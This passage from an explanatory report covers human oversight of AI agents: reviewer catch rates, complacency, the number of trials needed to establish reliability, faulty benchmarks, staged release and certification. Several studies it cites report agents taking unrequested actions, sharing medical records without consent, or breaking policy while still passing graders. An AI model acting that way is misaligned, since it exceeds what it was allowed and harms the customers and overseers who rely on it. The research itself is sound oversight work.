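Willison (2026), a software developer commenting on the study in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe. He points out that the check still misses 11% of the dangerous commands, and he would rather run agents without access to anything they could badly damage. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. That advice is consistent with its results only if the review involves more than answering another prompt.

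### When the work looks finished

Reviewers who have time to study an agent's work do better, though they still miss many errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an agent that wrote the code. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code broke one stated requirement but passed the automatic tests. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%.

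In 79% of the misses, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident after missing a defect as after fixing one, so a firm can't identify bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time spent was a better guide, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the difference was presumably the time needed for the repair.

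Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. People who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were not measurably better at catching the defects than people who rarely did.

A visible failure made participants more alert, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had openly failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If reviewers at work behave similarly, an incident will do little to keep them alert a month later.

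People without a technical background also approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these overreaching actions. Some of the approvals may reflect what people wanted, since 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, they approved 32%.

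Another group of 35 first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or have the agent ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the agent asked them about. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people who see fewer prompts will think harder about each one.

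| Reviewers | What they had to catch | Catch rate | Still wrong if q is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers | A dangerous command in a prompt | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in code that passed its tests | 39% | 1.2% |
| Yan's participants, asked about every action | An action nobody had requested | 60% | 0.8% |

The errors differ too much to rank the reviewers from the table. But none of these groups caught close to the 80% or 90% of errors that a firm might assume when estimating how many will get through. Under the break-even rule, if reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, a $2 check on a $40 refund is worthwhile only if the agent is wrong more than 37% of the time.

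### Why review can weaken as the agent improves

People found it hard to monitor machines long before there were AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, studied operators who supervised automated industrial plants. She wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Automatic alarms can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

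Bainbridge also pointed to a deeper problem with asking a person to check a machine that was brought in because it does the job better than a person. The person checking it also gets out of practice. A clerk who has spent a year only approving refunds may no longer know the returns policy well enough to spot a subtle breach. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

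Later experiments measured what happens when errors become rare by having people search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. In one by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and researchers have found the effect hard to reduce. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to wandering attention.

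If the targets were an agent's errors, reviewers who missed 7% of them at a 50% error rate would leave 3.5% of cases wrong. At a 1% error rate, reviewers who missed 30% would leave 0.3% wrong. The agent's error rate would be 50 times lower, but the error rate after review would be only about 12 times lower.

A better agent could even lead to more uncaught errors if its reviewers start catching a smaller share of them. Suppose the agent's error rate halves from 2% to 1%, and its reviewers used to catch 90% of errors. If they now catch 80%, 0.2% of actions are still wrong after review, the same as before. If they catch 70%, the figure rises to 0.3%. The risk is greater with good reviewers, because their catch rate can fall further. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors to begin with, halving the agent's error rate would reduce uncaught errors even if they stopped reviewing.

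Searching an image differs from reading a refund request, so these numbers are only a guide. But research on other kinds of automation supports the same conclusion. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that practice alone doesn't eliminate it. It appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention, as they do for most employees who approve an agent's work.

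People also adjust too little to how reliable a system is. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes research on automatic warning systems, including a 2007 paper by Wickens and Dixon. With a highly reliable system, people did better than they would have alone but worse than if they had always followed it. When reliability fell below about 75%, some still depended on the system when they would have done better to ignore it. The 75% figure applies to warnings, not to agents that issue refunds, but these findings mean that a reviewer may fail to overrule a bad agent or wrongly overrule a good one.

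Records of real code reviews are consistent with this. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to open-source software in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30% in reviewers' earlier reviews to 37% in their later ones. When all reviews were ranked by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 28% in the lowest tenth to 42% in the highest, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

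The changes did not get smaller over those months, and approval of human programmers' changes in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues therefore think habit explains the trend better than well-founded trust does. However, they did not measure the quality of the agents' code, and all four main agents received updates during the period. If the code improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it and comment less.

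*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks and watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who disagree with the agent less and less. Either sign could mean that reviewers are tired or that the agent has improved. A firm can't tell which unless it also knows how many errors there were to find, which it can arrange by planting some. If it adds 50 refund requests with known errors to the queue and reviewers stop 30, they catch about 60% of errors of that kind.

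Planted errors may also keep people alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways researchers tried to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them work in pairs. The only one that worked was to mix in short bursts of frequent targets and tell people how they had done. It also produced more false alarms, so a shop using it would block more good refunds.

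The firm can also change which cases people see. Suppose an automatic check flags 89% of bad actions and 2% of good ones (the 2% is an invented figure). Out of 10,000 actions, 200 of them bad, it flags 178 bad ones and 196 good ones. Almost half of these 374 flagged cases are errors, which is close to the condition in which Wolfe's participants missed just 7%. The other 9,626 cases contain only 22 errors, or about one in every 440. People are therefore likely to be much more useful reviewing the cases the check flags than those it passes, apart from a small sample of passed cases to estimate how many errors the check misses.

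### What inconsistency adds

People find it harder to learn when to trust an inconsistent agent. Suppose an employee watches an agent complete an exchange correctly. If the agent fails only on certain tasks, like agent B in the first section, it will complete the same exchange next time. If its failures are scattered, like agent A's, it still has a one in five chance of failing next time. Colleagues and ordinary software mostly behave like agent B on routine work, so people may trust an agent too much after seeing it succeed once.

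A firm could try to contain an inconsistent agent by forbidding dangerous kinds of action, but a person or program has to recognise those actions. Yan tested a language model that read the descriptions of an agent's tools and labelled what each could do, such as spend money or delete data. The model gave ten clear-cut tools the same labels in all ten runs, but for five of ten difficult tools, its label for the type of action varied between runs. When Yan simulated a rule that banned one type of action, using the labels let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped and blocked 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the share wrongly let through to 11% but raised the share wrongly blocked to 7%.

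The tools in this test were deliberately hard to classify, so a firm with a short list of familiar tools should do better. It can also label each tool once by hand, which removes the variation between runs. But a fixed label doesn't help with a general tool, such as one that runs any command, because the danger depends on what the agent does with it.

Inconsistency also makes audits take more work. If an agent handled every refund in the same way, an auditor could understand them all by reading one record. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports on 8,000 runs by agents using four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent, following an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions on the same question. Llama 3.1 70B was the least consistent, with an average of 4.2. An auditor who reads one successful run may therefore never see the sequence that causes trouble.

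*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) hypothesizes that the order in which an agent calls its tools varies much less than the details it gives them. Two runs of the Davis refund could both look up the order, calculate the saving and issue the return, yet send the money to different cards. An audit therefore has to compare the amounts, accounts and item numbers as well as the steps.

Variation in an agent's behaviour can still serve as a warning. On questions where an agent followed at most two sequences, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. With four or more sequences, it was right 41% to 65% of the time. Much of this gap arises because easy questions produce both consistent behaviour and correct answers. On the hardest questions, models that behaved consistently were wrong in 52 of 61 cases. A reviewer can reasonably look harder at requests that an agent handles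 in many different ways, but consistent handling is not a good reason to check less carefully.

### Whether the route matters if the result is right

Varied routes are arguably harmless as long as they lead to the same result. One good clerk may look up a customer's orders before the returns policy and another may do the reverse, and nobody minds. τ-bench and Princeton's outcome-consistency score both reflect this view, since neither grades the route. Forcing an agent to follow a fixed route could also make it worse at recovering from a failed search.

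The objection holds for steps that only gather information the agent is entitled to see, but not for steps that have consequences of their own. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested this on 47 simulated cases, based on real ones, in which an agent helps a patient obtain something like a new walker. The agent must get the patient's consent before sharing medical records and confirm each fact with a reliable source before acting on it. The simulation software checks these conditions at every action, so the grade doesn't depend on another model.

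Fourteen models attempted each case three times. They achieved every required outcome in 921 runs but broke at least one rule in 254 of those (28%). In 164 runs the agent lacked a permission it needed, and in 88 it did something the case prohibited. Breaking a rule can cause harm even when the agent achieves the outcome, for example if it sends a patient's records to a clinic without consent. Claude Opus 5 achieved the right outcome in 81.6% of its runs but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5%. The share of successful runs that broke a rule rose with difficulty, from 11% on the easiest cases to 45% on the hardest.

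Customer service has the same problem. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 conversations from τ-bench's airline tasks in which GPT-5 earned full marks although an AI judge flagged it for breaking procedure. The judge was right about 30 of them. In some, the agent offered compensation that the policy didn't allow, and in others it misstated the rules on cancellation or insurance, but none of these errors showed up in the final database. Air Canada lost its case against Jake Moffatt over a similar misstatement of the rules.

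Counts of broken rules can exaggerate the danger, because not every broken rule hurts somebody. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, got full marks. The procedures it checked included confirmations and follow-up checks after an action. If an agent skips the follow-up check on a correct refund, the customer loses nothing, but skipping the check again could let a refund error go unnoticed.

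An agent's route can therefore vary, as long as certain steps always come before others, such as an identity check before an address change and the customer's consent before a return. Ordinary software can enforce that order. If a firm already knows a good route, it can also give that route to the agent. When Vasudevan and colleagues did this for two models, the share of runs with the right outcome and no broken rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. These gains probably overstate what written procedures can do, because the routes were solutions to those exact cases.

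The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether an action matched their request, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. How closely they watched the agent depended on the risk and how much they trusted the agent, but also on how tired they were and how much time they had.

### Whether experienced users trust agents for good reasons

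Experienced users let an agent act without approving each step more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

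Anthropic interprets this as a change in method. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users may lose little protection by not approving each step. If an agent is wrong 2% of the time and a user catches 13.6% of errors at the approval prompts, removing the prompts raises the rate of uncaught errors only from 1.7% to 2%, and a few well-timed interruptions could offset that increase.

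Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code also suggests that some of the trust is justified. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff presumably know the agent's weaknesses better than most users do.

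Users mostly interrupt agents for reasons other than catching errors. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. New users had to approve every action by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering the settings. People who distrust an agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions, so users who get that far may have been more trusting from the start.

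In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, frequent users of agents caught no more of the hidden defects than less frequent users, which is another reason to doubt that using agents teaches people when to step in. The study was small and its tasks were unfamiliar, and people may develop better instincts about their own projects. Even so, the rise in interruptions is evidence only that experienced users still pay some attention. They may not be stopping the right actions.

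Trust is well placed if people relax their supervision most on the tasks where the agent makes the fewest errors. To test that, a firm would have to compare the error rates of work that users approved automatically with those of work they checked, for each kind of task. Anthropic's study doesn't measure this, but it found that among customers who build their own agents on the company's models, people played some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, probably because nobody can approve hundreds of steps one by one. VentureBeat's surveys found that firms became more cautious about unreviewed changes later in 2026, so individual users' habits may not predict what their employers will allow.

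Watching and interrupting also suits some kinds of work better than others. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to step in. The longest turns run for more than 45 minutes, well past the half hour for which Bainbridge thought people could keep watching. These problems may not matter much in programming, because a developer can test the result and undo a bad edit before anyone else uses it. Anthropic expects the shift away from approving each action to be slower, or to look different, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Payments are even harder to supervise this way, because an employee who interrupts an agent after a wrong payment can prevent the next one but still has to get the money back.

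## How much testing shows that an agent is reliable enough

A firm that wants to stop reviewing an agent's actions has to show that the agent's own error rate is no higher than the firm can tolerate. The number of trials needed grows quickly as the tolerated rate falls, and most test sets provide less evidence than their size suggests.

### Trials without an error

If an agent gets a share q of its actions wrong and its errors are independent, its chance of completing n trials without an error is (1 − q)^n. An agent that gets exactly 1% of refunds wrong has about a 5% chance of completing 299 in a row correctly, and a worse agent has less. A shop that sees 299 correct refunds can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. For any limit q, the number of error-free trials is

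n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q),

rounded up, which is roughly 3/q. If one error occurs, the firm needs about 58% more trials to reach the same conclusion.

| Limit on wrong actions | Example | Trials with no errors | Trials with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Order status | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | Refunds | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | One in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | Identity changes | 29,956 | 47,437 |

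The firm should decide how many errors to allow before testing starts. If it demands 299 perfect refunds, even an agent that gets only 0.1% wrong will fail about one time in four. If the test instead covers 473 refunds and allows one error, the same agent will pass 92% of the time. Starting again after each failure makes the test too easy. An agent at the 1% limit has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three 299-refund tests, compared with 5% for a single test.

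### Repeating the same tasks

Running one refund 299 times mostly shows how the agent handles that refund. If a tester runs each of T tasks K times, the runs are worth about as much as

TK / (1 + (K − 1)r)

independent trials, where r is the correlation between runs of the same task. For agent A in the first section, which is equally likely to fail on any task, r is 0 and every run counts in full. For agent B, which always passes or always fails a given task, r is 1 and only the number of tasks counts. A tester can estimate r from two familiar scores:

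r = (pass^2 − (pass^1)²) / (pass^1 × (1 − pass^1)).

The three-task example in the first section, with a pass^1 of 0.53 and a pass^2 of 0.43, gives an r of about 0.6. With that correlation, the 26 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues ran five times each would count as about 38 trials instead of 130. Even a perfect score on all 130 runs would leave room for a substantial error rate:

| Correlation r | Effective number of trials | Highest error rate consistent with a perfect score (95% confidence) |
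|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 2.3% |
| 0.6 | 38 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 26 | 10.9% |

A perfect score has no failures to estimate r from, so a cautious tester would assume that r is 1 and count each task only once. More repeats help little, because at an r of 0.6 the 26 tasks can never count as more than 43 trials, however often the agent attempts them. Showing an error rate below 1% would take 204 tasks with five runs each at that r, or 299 different tasks with one run each. Repeats are still the only way to find out whether the agent fails the same tasks every time or fails them only on some attempts.

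Different tasks can also be too alike to count as independent evidence. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of agents' unwanted side effects with 201 tasks built from 47 templates. Tasks from the same template differ in their names, records and wording, so the researchers treat the template as the unit for their statistics. A shop that generates 3,000 refund requests from ten templates may likewise have much less evidence than it would from 3,000 independent requests. How much less depends on how strongly results from the same template are correlated, and that correlation can be low. In *Humanity's First Exam*, failing one question only weakly predicted failing its near-copies.

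### Errors in the test

Faulty tasks limit how much reliability a test can show. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench have wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. An agent that did everything right would score 52% if it were marked wrong on all 24.

*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) gives results with and without faulty tasks for an agent based on GPT-4o, an older model. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the agent's single-attempt score from 42% to 60% and its pass^5 from 20% to 32%. These scores imply that the agent passed ten tasks all five times in both cases, so its pass^5 rose only because there were fewer tasks. They also imply that 31 tasks remained, five more than in the Princeton study, so researchers don't fully agree on which tasks are faulty.

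*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a wrong answer key in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations and know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent made the right changes and correctly answered $708, but it failed because the key required $1,628, a total that included the cancelled flights.

Wrong answer keys can make a zero-error test almost impossible to pass. If 1% of the keys are wrong, even a perfect agent has a 5% chance of passing all 299 tasks. The test's own error rate therefore has to be far lower than the error rate allowed for the agent.

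Graders can also be too lenient. *Veritas* (2026) reports that in 24 of τ²-bench's airline tasks, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, and the grader gives an agent that does nothing the same result as one that handles the request properly. If a grader misses half of all wrong actions, 299 trials with no recorded errors show only that the error rate is below about 2%.

Language models can help find faulty benchmark tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcript, policy and answer key from failed τ-bench runs and asked whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. This skips runs that passed, so it can't reveal a grader that passes runs it should fail. A firm would also need someone to read a sample of the successful runs.

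### Real customers and simulated ones

The customers in these tests are usually language models. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, which used GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and succeeded 77.8% of the time with the easiest one. It therefore failed about 1.6 times as often with people as with that model.

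The simulated customers tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at once, while a person might just ask for help with a return. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and people were polite much less often. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the participants as it simulated customers, some of its behavior became more human, but it resembled them less overall.

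The participants also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic grades. They considered 71% of the conversations graded as failures to be successful, and 33% of those graded as passes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their opinions can't replace the grades, because a customer may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids. But the disagreement is another reason not to treat a benchmark's failure rate as the rate of wrong actions.

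A firm can't reliably predict its live error rate by multiplying its simulated one by 1.6, because the study used one main agent, the participants were role-playing with none of their own money at stake, and some of the tasks were faulty. The ratio could be quite different for an agent that rarely fails. Still, 299 perfect conversations with simulated customers do not show that the error rate with real ones is below 1%. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks.

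### Releasing an agent in stages

Firms can gather the missing evidence from live requests. They need it because many have seen AI features pass their tests and then fail customers, and some of the teams that Pan and colleagues studied lacked good automatic tests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) lists staged release, transaction caps, sampled reviews and rollback among the controls a financial firm can place around an agent.

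The example below is an invented shop with 1,000 refund requests a day and a 1% tolerance.

| Stage | What it can detect | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| *Shadow running*: the agent proposes decisions while staff handle the requests | Wrong decisions on real requests | 299 checked decisions in under a day |
| *Limited traffic*: the agent handles 5% of requests and staff check every one | Errors in its conversations and tool calls | 299 checked refunds in 6 days |
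| *Value cap*: the agent issues refunds up to $50 alone | Errors on small refunds only | 299 checked refunds below the cap |
| *Sampled audit*: the agent handles all requests and staff check 50 a day | Common errors and gradual changes | 299 checked refunds in 6 days |
| *Automatic rollback*: requests return to staff if an audit finds four errors in a day | Sudden increases in errors | 50 checked refunds a day |

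Shadow running is the safest stage, but the agent never talks to the customer, so the shop won't see mistakes that follow from the agent's own questions. The staff decisions used to check the agent are also sometimes wrong. If staff get 1% of refunds wrong, even a perfect agent will disagree with them on about 1% of refunds, and somebody has to work out who was right.

The checks at every stage have to be more careful than ordinary approvals. Participants in Yan's study stopped 60% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. If the shop's staff notice the same share of wrong refunds, 299 refunds that all look correct to them show only that the error rate is below about 1.7%.

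A value cap mainly limits losses. Correct refunds of $30 are weak evidence that the agent will handle $500 refunds correctly, because those may involve different products and rules. The shop should therefore collect new evidence each time it raises the cap.

Audits are slow to find rare errors. If one refund in 10,000 goes to the wrong person, an audit of 50 refunds a day will take an average of 200 days to find one, by which time the shop will have made about 20 such mistakes. Sudden increases in the error rate are easier to spot. Under the four-error rule, an agent with a 1% error rate would trigger a rollback less than once a year on average. If its error rate jumped to 10%, it would have a 75% chance of triggering one each day. If the rate rose to 5%, the rule would take about four days on average to trigger a rollback.

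### When the agent changes

Test results apply to the version that was tested. Hsu and colleagues treat the whole installed system as the subject of the test, including the model, its tools, its permissions and the software around it. The example certificates in their draft expire after one month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially.

Strict error limits are hard to verify in that time. A firm that makes 1,000 identity changes a day would need to check every change for 30 days and find no errors to show an error rate below 0.01%. If test evidence were valid for only one month, it would expire at about the time the firm finished collecting it.

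Some changes need less retesting than others. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies agents and sells insurance for them, recommends retesting only the affected parts if a firm can show that the rest is unchanged. Its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the international Financial Stability Board, lists new models, prompts, data sources, permissions and customer groups among changes that should prompt reassessment. The effect of a lower payment cap is probably easier to isolate than that of a new model, which could change the agent's behaviour on any request.

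AIUC's certification standard, AIUC-1, gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of a change that should need formal approval. That threshold is too coarse for an agent working without review, because a drop in success rate from 99% to 91% would not reach it but would mean nine times as many errors. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend repeating tests over time even when the agent stays the same, because the databases and data formats around it change.

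### The limits of testing

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the most critical software often has to be more dependable than anyone can demonstrate. They later recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that their discussions began with requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the zero-error formula, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion failure-free hours, or about 34 years with 10,000 copies running continuously.

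A good record is also weaker evidence of future reliability than it seems. If every possible error rate seemed equally likely before testing, then after 299 correct refunds, the chance that the next 299 will all be correct is only about 50%. The chance is 95% for the next 15.

Adding a second system doesn't avoid the need for extensive testing. If an agent and an automatic check each fail once in 1,000 cases, they would fail together once in a million only if their mistakes were independent. Confirming that rate directly would take millions of trials.

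Developers can also use evidence other than test results. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) argues that they should produce direct evidence that their software is dependable. For a short program that compares a refund with a limit, an engineer can read the code and check how it handles cases that no test tried. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, so this kind of evidence is more useful for the software around an agent than for the agent itself.

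Using ordinary software to block an agent's errors can considerably reduce the testing needed. Suppose a firm tolerates one wrong identity change in 10,000 and uses software to block changes to the wrong account. If the agent attempts a wrong change less than 1% of the time and the software blocks at least 99% of those attempts, the firm meets its limit. It could test the agent on 299 ordinary requests and the software on 299 attempted changes to the wrong account. That would require 598 trials without a failure instead of 29,956. The combined confidence would be at least 90% instead of 95%, and the attempted changes would have to resemble the agent's real mistakes.

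Another option is to keep gathering evidence after release. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts established engineering methods to AI, including monitoring in live use and tracking how reliability improves as developers fix faults. It also says new measurements and safeguards are urgently needed because AI systems change so quickly. Monitoring works best where the firm can tolerate the first few errors. It is a poor substitute for evidence from before release when a single error could destroy the only copy of a customer's records.

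Most refunds require far less reliability than one failure in a billion. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Testing can readily show that an agent's failure rate is below 1%, and showing that it is below 0.1% is practical for a firm with enough requests and careful graders.

### Standards, certificates and insurance

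Recent standards for agents mostly let firms decide what error rate is acceptable. Hsu and colleagues note that the risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, contains no metric or threshold for reliability. In April 2026, US banking regulators also excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on managing the risks of models.

Hsu and colleagues propose to fill this gap with a standard profile for each agent, developed with the non-profit benchmarking group MLCommons. The profile would state whether the firm had described its agent, tested it, or had an independent assessor test it. Some requirements are pass-or-fail, like Lonkar's limits on critical errors. If approval logs showed that staff were accepting everything by reflex, the profile would rate the agent as more independent than its settings suggest.

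One example requirement in the draft is that the agent attempt no catastrophic action during the test. How much passing proves depends on the number of trials. With 95% confidence, no attempts in 20 independent trials would show only that the rate is below 14%, while none in 2,995 would show that it is below 0.1%. The draft leaves open how many times to repeat a test when an agent's behaviour varies or its errors could be serious.

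The July 2026 version of AIUC-1, a standard already in use, requires outside experts to test agents' tool calls at least every three months and calls for transaction caps, but it sets no pass rate. In AIUC's example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund, the test report records the criteria and results, and the financial firm decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The voice-agent company ElevenLabs holds the AIUC-1 certificate. *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, written by Limebear for ElevenLabs, says the company's agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of 417 per category. If a category's tests were independent and the agents passed them all, the failure rate on tests of that kind would be below about 0.7%. But these tests were deliberate attempts to make the agents misbehave, so they don't measure how often an agent gets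 an ordinary refund wrong.

The certificate also made ElevenLabs eligible for insurance. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy covers the actions of voice agents that the company's customers use. Insurance can pay for some of the damage an agent causes, but it doesn't show that the agent meets a particular error rate.

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser compares this arrangement with that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose clients paid for their own ratings. AIUC's founders reply that lenient certification would cost the company money, because it would bear losses on the agents it insures. That incentive is strongest for errors that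 lead to claims. It is weaker for errors that go unnoticed, such as when an agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer never finds out.

Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions an audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results. A buyer who plans to stop reviewing the agent's work should also ask how many independent trials the agent had for each kind of action and how many it failed. Without both numbers, the buyer can't calculate an upper limit on the error rate.
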